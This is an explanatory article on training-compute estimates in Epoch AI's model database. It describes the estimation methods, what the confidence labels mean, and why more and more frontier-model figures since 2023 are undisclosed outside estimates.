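# The rising share of low-confidence training-compute estimates in AI model databases

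## Training compute and the growth rates drawn from it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Public databases record this figure for each model, and the largest database belongs to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch AI calculates from its records that the compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold every year since 2020. Forecasters and policy researchers use this rate, but many of the recent records behind it are outsiders' estimates because developers mostly stopped publishing the figure around 2022.

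Progress in machine learning comes from compute, data and better algorithms. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) studies compute because it is the easiest of the three to quantify. Compute also gives a rough advance indication of what a model will be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how regulators increasingly use it for that reason to identify models of potential concern. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

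### What the figure counts

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The V100, a chip that Nvidia sold for AI work in the late 2010s, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Running continuously at that speed, one V100 would need almost 80 years to perform the 3.1e23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

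The number of operations in a training run depends mainly on the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model, and the amount of data. Every piece of text that passes through the model sets off calculations involving its parameters, so a model with twice the parameters and twice the data needs about four times the compute.

Developers train a language model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and the training procedure adjusts its parameters so that it predicts the text better. Everything after that is post-training. At the leading companies, post-training consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens behavior that scores well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes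 this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

Epoch AI's training-compute field covers both stages. According to *Estimation*, the database's methods page, it also includes the compute of any pretrained model that a developer used as a starting point. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by post-training an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The database lists V3 at 3.4e24 FLOP and R1 at 4.0e24, which leaves about 6e23 for the extra training.

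### Why growth appears as a straight line

The sizes involved differ so much that an ordinary chart cannot hold them. Here are four well-known models with their figures from Epoch AI:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7e17 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 23.5 |
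| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 26.7 |

On a linear chart of training compute one metre high, with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-3 would sit about half a millimetre above the bottom and AlexNet less than a millionth of a millimetre. Plotting the logarithm of compute makes all three models distinguishable. Each step of one on that scale is a factor of ten, called an order of magnitude, and half a step is a factor of about three.

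A logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and the points fall along a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (years since the start)

Here b is the slope, in orders of magnitude per year, and the annual growth factor is 10 to the power b. A slope of 0.7 means that compute grows by a factor of 5 each year. A doubling is 0.30 of an order of magnitude, so at this slope compute doubles every 0.43 years, or a little over five months.

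From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the logarithm of training compute rose by 3.2 in 5.1 years, which means compute grew about 4.2x a year. This estimate depends entirely on two models, and either could be unusual for its time. Epoch instead uses linear regression on the logarithms, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points for all the selected models.

### Epoch AI's database

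The database grew out of a 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues, who assembled 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010 (roughly 1.5x a year) and about every six months afterwards (roughly 4x a year). They also tentatively identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015. This group started with 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the rest, and its compute doubled about every ten months. It had fewer than 20 members, chosen partly by intuition, and the authors acknowledged that its slower growth might be noise.

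Earlier estimates of the growth rate differed widely. Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI used 15 systems and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Lyzhov then added seven newer models and found a doubling time of over two years for 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the largest model of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. The estimates also depend on what counts as training. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP, about 300 times less than Lyzhov's comparison implies. The most likely explanation is a change in whether simulation counts, since Epoch AI noted in 2024 that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to generate training data.

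By November 2026 the database had over 3,700 models. Staff add models from academic papers, press releases and news, and use an automated weekly search to find new releases. They aim to enter major models within two weeks. Epoch AI defines three overlapping categories that matter for reading the trends.

- A notable model meets at least one of five criteria: it advanced the state of the art, gathered over 1,000 academic citations, had over a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to develop, or has clear historical significance.
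- A frontier model was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. The bar rises by itself as models grow. In an earlier version of the database page, with about 3,500 models, the cut-off was the ten largest, and older analyses use that definition.
- A large-scale model took more than 1e23 FLOP, a fixed line that some regulations also use.

The number of models above the fixed compute threshold has grown quickly. Epoch AI counted only two in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone. GPT-3's training compute of 3.1e23 FLOP was exceptional when it appeared, but Grok 4 used more than a thousand times as much.

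In its late-2026 documentation, Epoch AI counts 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are notable, 521 are or may be large-scale, and 138 are frontier models. Only 1,429 models, or 38%, have a figure for training compute. Models without one cannot appear on a chart of compute or enter the ranking used to identify frontier models, so the trend covers only models whose compute someone has been able to estimate.

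### The rate in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch puts the total rise along the trend among the top five models at about 10,000-fold. Its 2024 trend study recommended a figure of 4x to 5x a year for notable and frontier models, so the estimate has been fairly stable.

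Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the headline rate. The underlying rate can't be observed directly, so it is estimated by fitting a line to a limited set of models. The models scatter around that line, and its slope depends a little on which ones happened to be released. The interval reflects how much this kind of chance might have affected the slope. If one could rerun history many times with the same underlying rate and calculate an interval from each run, about nine in ten of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval is not a range within which 90% of models fall, since individual models can lie far from the line.

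Epoch AI explains the calculation most fully for a different chart, which covers all notable models since 2010. It fitted a line to 428 models and calculated the interval from the standard error of the slope, a measure of how precisely the data determine the slope. The estimated growth rate was 4.7x a year, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although the text introducing the chart gives 4.4x. The line accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. On a logarithmic scale, the interval is about half as wide as the one for frontier language models, as expected with far more models and a longer period.

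Epoch states that the calculation assumes the compute figures are unbiased and that noise in them does not matter much. Scatter among the recorded values widens the interval, whether it comes from real differences between models or from poor estimates. But an error that moved all the recent estimates in the same direction would change the slope of the line and leave the points as close to it as before, so the interval would not widen to reflect the error.

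The difference between 4x and 6x annual growth compounds. Over four years, compute grows 256-fold at 4x and almost 1,300-fold at 6x.

### What depends on the rate

The number of models that a regulatory compute threshold will catch depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6x a year to 2030, and projects about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) combines a growth rate from Epoch's data with a slower one from a separate analysis of chip supply, and projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 1e25 threshold by the end of 2028. Cost projections also depend on compute growth. In Epoch's scenario, the 4.6x trend leads to a computing cluster worth $200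 billion by 2030. Training costs have risen more slowly than compute, at 3.5x a year by the estimate in Epoch AI's dashboard, because each dollar buys more computing power every year. The growth rate also affects explanations of why models improve. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's gains in language models to scale and the rest to better methods. If compute has grown more slowly than the records indicate, algorithms must have contributed more to those gains, and forecasts of what happens when chips or money run short would change.

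### The uncertain end of the line

All these uses involve projecting the trend forward, so they depend on whether it still holds. That has to be judged from the newest models, since even well-documented models from 2020 and 2021 cannot show whether the trend has continued. The newest models now have the least certain compute estimates. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, for example, so Epoch AI estimated it at 2.1e25 FLOP from secondhand reports about how long the training took and on what hardware. Epoch grades each record by its likely error, and GPT-4 has the lowest grade, Speculative, which means that the true value should lie within a factor of about 31 in either direction.

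That margin is very wide relative to the growth rate. At 5x a year, compute takes about 17 months to grow by a factor of 10 and just over two years to grow by a factor of 31. Epoch AI's published summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. If compute grew from there at 5x a year, the largest run would use about 5e27 FLOP by December 2026. A model released that month with a Speculative estimate of 5e27 FLOP could have used as little compute as the trend predicts for late 2024, or as much as it predicts for early 2029.

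## How undisclosed compute is estimated and labelled

The factor of 31 attached to GPT-4 is so large because OpenAI disclosed little about the model. Other records have firmer evidence, and the possible error depends mostly on which facts the developer published. Anyone who knows the number of parameters and the amount of training text can calculate training compute to within tens of percent. With only test scores or a leaked description of the hardware, the calculation needs guesses that can each be wrong by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI uses the most direct method the facts allow, then gives the record a confidence label based on the remaining error.

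### Figures that developers state

The best evidence is a total stated by the developer, which Epoch AI copies into the database. Inflection AI stated 1.0e25 FLOP when it announced its Inflection-2 model. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists at 1e25 FLOP or more, Inflection-2 is the only one whose total comes directly from an announcement.

Even papers that state their total compute don't all use the same units. AI chips carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, and some authors count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts two, as chip makers usually do when they rate speed, so a total copied unchanged from one of these papers would be half what it should be in Epoch AI's database. Other authors use petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is the work of a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s for a day, or a little under 1e20 FLOP.

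A developer's own total is also an estimate. In its guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) asks providers for figures accurate to within 30%, partly because some must estimate compute before training ends. An error of 30% is about 0.11 orders of magnitude, much less than the usual uncertainty in outsiders' estimates. Developers' totals may differ by more than that because they count different things as training, which matters when comparing models from different years.

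Some statements give compute only relative to another model. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at about 8.4e24 FLOP. Inflection's percentage may be accurate, but this figure also depends on the uncertain estimate for GPT-4. Epoch instead recorded 1.0e25 FLOP, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 on a range of tests and probably used at least as much compute.

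### Counting operations

Without a stated total, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations. For most language models the count reduces to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. If the developer trained the model on the same text more than once, the tokens in that text count each time.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model processes each token by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how to reduce the error. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The previous layer needs the second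 result for its own calculation. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 with its parameters open to download, is a well-documented example. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 70e9 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP

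Meta also published the computing time, which allows a second estimate of the total. The run took 1,720,320 hours on A100 chips, summed over all the chips. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, this comes to 7.7e23 FLOP. The two results differ by about 9%. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, gives both calculations.

The formula needs both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, because a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. In the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens needed 7.5e22 FLOP, while a model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens needed 1.3e23 FLOP.

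The formula is approximate because some parameters are used in little or no arithmetic. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind current language models, describes a model with 213 million parameters trained on 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6e18 FLOP, but Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0e18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters that form a lookup table for words and need no multiplication. Such tables are a much smaller share of a large model, so the error is smaller.

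The error can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the formula requires the number of parameters active for each token, which developers do not always publish. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, entering the total instead makes the estimate ten times too high.

The result is also only as reliable as the weaker input. For a June 2024 version of GLM-4, a Chinese language model, the developer said it used ten trillion tokens but gave no parameter count. In the note in its record, Epoch AI takes 200 billion parameters from an outside guess that cited no source, and uses the same arithmetic as for Llama 2-70B to get 1.2e25 FLOP. If GLM-4 had 100 billion active parameters, the estimate would be half as large.

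### Chips and training time

Hardware provides another route to the total when the developer describes its computers but not its data or the model's size:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

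Epoch AI's standard example is ImageGPT, an image-generation model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch had to supply the other values needed to estimate the training compute.

The first gap was the number format. Chips work faster when they store each number in 16 bits instead of 32, so a chip has a different peak speed for each format. OpenAI did not name the format. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because a large company training a large model in 2020 had good reason to use the faster option. In that format the V100 can reach its peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, but only on its tensor cores, circuits specialized for the matrix multiplications in AI models, and some model designs make poor use of them. Epoch would normally assume a utilization of 30% to 40%, and it chose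 30% for this reason. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125e12 × 0.30 = 8.1e21 FLOP

The choice of utilization rate changes the estimate modestly. The estimate would be 1.1e22 at 40% and 1.35e22 at 50%, the top of the typical range for large training runs. Measured rates sometimes fall outside that range. The examples Epoch collected run from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model, and one software system reportedly reached 62%. Developers rarely publish the rate, and the database lists it for only 63 of 3,731 models.

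A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT, a model for medical records, was trained for one week on a single V100, but its paper does not state the format or whether the tensor cores were used. Epoch AI estimates that this alone could change the answer by a factor of four. If the ImageGPT estimate were four times too high, the true figure would be about 2e21. When a paper also doesn't name the chip, Epoch assumes Google's own chips for a Google model and otherwise uses an average speed for hardware in papers from that year. In its table for 2018, the average 16-bit speed is almost 12 times the average 32-bit speed, so someone who also has to guess the format could be wrong by an order of magnitude.

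Epoch checked the method on several models by estimating compute both from operation counts and from hardware details. The two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. But these models had enough published detail for both calculations, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are when Epoch must guess the chip or the training time.

### Inferring compute from test scores

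Many developers now publish neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, but they still publish benchmark scores. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a model's scores can be used to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI describes this method, called benchmark imputation.

1. Collect scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, for models with known training compute and for the models in question. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, is one such test.
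2. For each benchmark, fit a curve that relates the known models' scores to their training compute.
3. Use the curve to find the amount of compute that matches the score of each model with unknown compute.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.
5. Add any other evidence, such as how many chips the developer owned.

The curve is a sigmoid, which has the shape of a stretched S. Scores start near the level of random guessing, climb as compute increases and flatten as they approach the maximum. If x is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, a common form is:

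score = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

L is the score from guessing, U the maximum score, m the point halfway up the curve and k its steepness. Solving for x gives the estimate:

x = m + (1/k) × ln((score − L) / (U − score))

This step is less reliable near the flat ends of the curve, where small differences in how a developer runs the test would have a large effect on the estimate. On a hypothetical test with a guessing score of 25%, a maximum of 100% and a steepness of 2, raising the score from 60% to 62% corresponds to 13% more compute, while raising it from 95% to 97% corresponds to 86% more. Using several benchmarks helps because a model near the top of one may be in the middle of another.

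A score also depends on how efficiently the developer used compute. Better methods let newer models reach the same score with less compute, so old models would make a poor reference group. Epoch therefore fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it judged that the closed models it was estimating were probably more efficient than Llama 3. If those closed models are also more efficient than the reference models, the estimates will still be too high.

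To test the method, Epoch removed a model with known compute, fitted the curves to the others and estimated the removed model's compute (leave-one-out cross-validation). In one version, it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Removed from the data | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
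| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest run | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle run | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest run | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

Across all the data, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for a method that uses no information about the training run. However, every model in the test had published or calculable compute, while the method is intended for companies that keep their training secret. Cross-validation cannot measure how much those companies' training methods differ from everyone else's.

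Epoch used this procedure to estimate 3.8e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1.6e25 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The procedure is unsuitable for some of the most important recent models. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering. This raises their scores but isn't part of training, so Epoch did not apply the curves to them. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because improved methods would have made its training compute look higher than it was. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 1e25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora, and OpenAI had more computing power than Movie Gen would have needed. Epoch concluded that Sora probably took more than 1e25 FLOP but did not give a specific figure.

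Imputed figures are useless for studying how test scores depend on compute, because that relationship is already built into them. Researchers can remove these records using the database's field for the estimation method.

### Leaks and credible ranges

For some models, outsiders have only a leaked description of a computing cluster, a remark about cost or a vague statement in an announcement. They turn each of these into a plausible range for one input to the compute estimate, then multiply the ranges. Epoch AI mentions developers who say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. "Months" could mean two or six, a threefold difference in that input alone.

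Training compute can be estimated from cost. Dividing the cost of a run by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large, a French model, at 1.1e25 FLOP from its known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's comments suggested a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch derived a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. It recorded 3.4e25, close to the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

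The best-known training-compute estimate based on leaked details is for GPT-4. Four months after the model's release, Patel and Wong (2023) published the leaked information in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* for SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry. They said it came from many sources, whom they did not name in the public part of the article, and they kept the technical details for paying subscribers. They described GPT-4 as having over a trillion parameters but using only some of them at a time. The total parameter count would therefore be misleading in the formula for counting operations, and it is easier to estimate compute from the hardware.

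The cluster size most often repeated since then is about 25,000 A100 chips. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the training time in Epoch's database as 90 to 100 days. With 95 days, the A100's 16-bit speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 33%, the calculation is:

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 312e12 × 0.33 = 2.1e25 FLOP

This matches Epoch's recorded value. If the chip count is right, the remaining uncertainty is fairly small, ranging from 1.8e25 FLOP (90 days at 30% utilization) to 3.4e25 (100 days at 50%). The chip count matters more. Another reported figure, 10,000 A100s, would reduce the total to 8.5e24 with duration and utilization unchanged. Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI wanted to scale up by 100x from GPT-3, which would mean 3.1e25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate is 68 times GPT-3's compute, which is at least roughly consistent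 with that aim.

Epoch AI also bases other estimates on the GPT-4 figure. It used the figure for Inflection-2.5 and describes Claude 3 Opus as similar to GPT-4 in training compute. The link to GPT-4 is less direct for Claude Opus 4. Epoch reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, like GPT-4, that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4 is larger still. It estimated a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP for Opus 4 and recorded 1.5e26.

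Two methods gave very different estimates of the training compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Benchmark imputation gave 6.4e25 FLOP. In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a data center in Arizona, and a training run of 90 to 165 days (both ranges are 10th to 90th percentile). At about 1e15 FLOP/s per chip in 16-bit format and 40% utilization, the two low values together imply 1.2e26 FLOP and the two high values 5.7e26. The middle, about 2.6e26, is four times the benchmark estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports the higher estimate, since it puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 only slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4, which took about 5e26 FLOP.

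When a developer hasn't disclosed even partial details, Epoch AI may estimate the training time or the number of chips from typical runs. This is a reasonable guess for one model, but it makes the estimate resemble what other developers were already doing, so a run that departed sharply from the trend would be hard to recognize.

### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI gives each record one of three labels. Each label represents a 90% interval around the recorded value, so about one in ten true values should fall outside their intervals.

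- **Confident** means within a factor of 3 in either direction, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude.
- **Likely** means within a factor of 10, or 1 order of magnitude.
- **Speculative** means within a factor of 31, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Epoch staff choose the label by considering which inputs they had to assume and how wrong each assumption could be. A record is Confident if the developer reported everything directly or if the figure follows from reported details without assumptions. It is also Confident if only utilization is missing, because the usual range of 30% to 50% cannot produce an error near a factor of 3. Further ambiguity can move a record to Likely, as with MedBERT, where the number format could cause a fourfold error. Staff label an estimate Speculative if it rests almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported inputs, as with GPT-4.

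These rules leave room for judgment. The GLM-4 record is labelled Likely even though its parameter count came from an unsourced guess. Cross-validation suggests that benchmark imputation is off by up to a factor of 5, which would support Likely, but Epoch AI lists benchmark scores among the possible grounds for Speculative. The more cautious label makes sense for closed models, which may differ from the models used in the cross-validation.

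### Converting a label to a standard deviation

Expressing these errors as standard deviations, which measure the typical size of an error, makes it easier to work out how they affect a growth rate. If errors in the logarithm of compute follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero, so dividing half the width of a label's interval by 1.645 gives the standard deviation. For Confident, half the width is log₁₀(3) = 0.477, so the standard deviation is 0.477 / 1.645 = 0.29 orders of magnitude.

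| Label | 90% interval for a recorded 1e25 FLOP | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Time for compute to grow that much at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.3e24 to 3.0e25 | 0.29 | 5 months |
| Likely | 1.0e24 to 1.0e26 | 0.61 | 10 months |
| Speculative | 3.2e23 to 3.1e26 | 0.91 | 16 months |

Under the same assumption, a Confident record has a 10% chance of being wrong by more than a factor of 3, compared with 43% for a Likely record and 60% for a Speculative one. A Speculative record has a 27% chance of being wrong by more than a factor of 10.

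The bell curve is a convenient assumption, since a label specifies only the two ends of an interval. Real estimates could include more extreme errors than the curve implies, for example when a leak is false. Epoch's staff also set the interval by judgment, and no one can check whether nine in ten true values fall inside it until developers disclose them.

Standard deviations can also be built up from the inputs, and for GPT-4.5 the result is surprisingly small. Epoch's range for the number of chips corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.16 orders of magnitude, and its range for the duration to 0.10. Treating 30% to 50% as a 90% interval for utilization adds another 0.07. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares:

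√(0.16² + 0.10² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.20

That corresponds to a 90% interval of about a factor of 2 either way, which is narrow enough for the Confident label. But the calculation covers only the uncertainty within the chosen ranges. If OpenAI used a different cluster, or trained in an 8-bit format that doubles the chips' peak speed, the true figure could lie well outside the interval. A label with a wide interval makes some allowance for such mistakes.

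### Limits of the labels

Epoch can label a training-compute total Confident even if it calculated the total from chip-hours and a guessed utilization, the developer never stated it, and the published details do not determine it. The estimation-method field is more informative about how a total was obtained. For Llama 2-70B, which is labelled Confident, that field lists both hardware details and operation counting.

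The label also covers training compute, parameters and training dataset size together, and describes the most uncertain of those that have a value. Epoch AI notes that this is typically compute. But if a developer states its training compute exactly and Epoch has to guess the dataset size, the record may be labelled Speculative because of the dataset. The compute figure can therefore be more certain than its label indicates, but it should not be less certain.

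Many records have a confidence label but no compute figure. Of the 3,731 models in the database, 3,535 have an entry in the confidence field, but only 1,429 have a value for training compute. At least 2,106 of those entries therefore describe something other than training compute. Anyone measuring the uncertainty of the compute data has to exclude these records first.

Another limitation is that the three intervals are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, while the evidence often is not. Epoch reasoned that Claude Opus 4's training compute could be three times lower than the recorded 1.5e26 FLOP, but only a third higher. The interval for the model's Speculative label extends 31-fold in both directions, up to 4.7e27 FLOP, which is over nine times the compute of Grok 4. In other cases the evidence supports only a minimum. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list above 1e25 FLOP, eight have no estimate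 beyond exceeding that threshold, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A March 2026 copy of Epoch's files on DataHub, a dataset-sharing site, has separate columns for lower and upper bounds on training compute, but a chart or regression that uses only the main figure and its label will leave out these bounds.

Three grades are also too coarse to describe each record well. For GPT-4, the Speculative interval runs from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The low end is less than the compute used to train Llama 2-70B. The high end is impossible with the reported hardware, since 25,000 A100s running at full speed for 100 days could perform only 6.7e25 FLOP. Anyone who accepts the hardware reports should therefore be more certain about GPT-4 than its label suggests, while doubts about them would justify keeping the wide interval, although its low end would still look implausible.

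Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP uses a different scale, which marks most estimates as High-precision or Low-precision. GPT-4 is Low-precision there instead of Speculative. The two scales do not correspond closely. Epoch labels its estimate of 1.2e25 FLOP for a January 2024 version of GLM-4 High-precision, but it labelled the same figure Likely for the June version.

The meaning of the labels has changed. Epoch AI originally called the field "Epistemic status" and renamed it "Confidence" in October 2023. An early 2024 version of the *Epoch Database Guide* defines the labels by the kind of evidence, without numerical bounds. "Confident" then meant that authors or other relevant sources had reported all the inputs and that Epoch had made no significant assumptions. "Likely" meant that Epoch had assumed some inputs but had most of the key information, and "Speculative" meant that it had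 made several assumptions that could be wrong. Two other labels marked entries awaiting review ("Unverified") and entries with known mistakes ("Wrong").

According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the definition based on 90% intervals dates from 19 June 2024. The old and new rules usually give the same label, but an estimate that depends on several small assumptions could have been Speculative under the old wording and Confident under the new one if its total error stays below a factor of 3. The changelog does not mention any regrading of older records, so differences between the labels of models added before and after June 2024 may reflect the change in rules as well as any change in what developers disclose.

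## How the share of confirmed figures has changed since 2022

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, has a table listing the model's total training compute (3.14e23 FLOP), parameters (175 billion) and training tokens (300 billion). Readers could check the total, since 6 × 175e9 × 300e9 comes to 3.15e23. Google disclosed even more about its language model PaLM in April 2022. The PaLM paper gives 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, which imply 2.5e24 FLOP, as well as the number of chips, the hours they ran and their utilization (46.2%).

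In March 2023, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* without the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset, citing competition and safety. The report charts the model's error against training compute, but OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, so readers cannot get the total from it. Within two months, Google had also stopped giving such figures. Its PaLM 2 report stated that the largest version was much smaller than PaLM and used more training compute, but gave no figure for either.

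### The largest models since 2020

The table below lists leading models and the training compute Epoch AI records for each. A figure is confirmed if the developer stated it or if it follows, without further assumptions, from details the developer stated. For models above 1e25 FLOP, the last column gives the grade, High-precision or Low-precision, from Epoch AI's separate list of such models.

| Model | Developer | Released | Recorded compute (FLOP) | Confirmed? | Epoch AI's grade |
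|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | Yes | Confident |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3e23 | Yes | Confident |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | Yes | Confident |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | No | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | No | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | No | Low-precision |
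| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | No | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Yes | High-precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | No | High-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | No | Low-precision |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | None (above 1e25) | No | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | No | Speculative |
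| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | No | Not on the list |

Since March 2023, four models have in turn held the record for the largest recorded training run: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok-3 and Grok 4. All four figures are outside estimates. The only confirmed figure after PaLM is for Llama 3.1-405B, for which Meta published both the parameter count and the number of training tokens (6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.8e25). That figure was close to the frontier at the time but below the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

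The table stops in July 2025 because Epoch AI's published summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. For 2026, Kaplan gave no totals but said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train.

An unconfirmed figure can still be fairly precise. xAI never published the total training compute for Grok-3, but the company and its owner, Elon Musk, spoke openly about the computing cluster. Epoch estimated the total from those statements and the training time, and graded the estimate High-precision.

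### Models above 1e25 FLOP, year by year

Epoch AI's list has 33 models, the newest from mid-2025. Sorting them by announcement year gives a rough picture of how the evidence has changed. OpenAI's o3 counts under 2024 because the company announced it that December, although it released the model in April 2025.

| Announced | Models | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative | Without any figure |
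|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 18 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 2025 (to mid-year) | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

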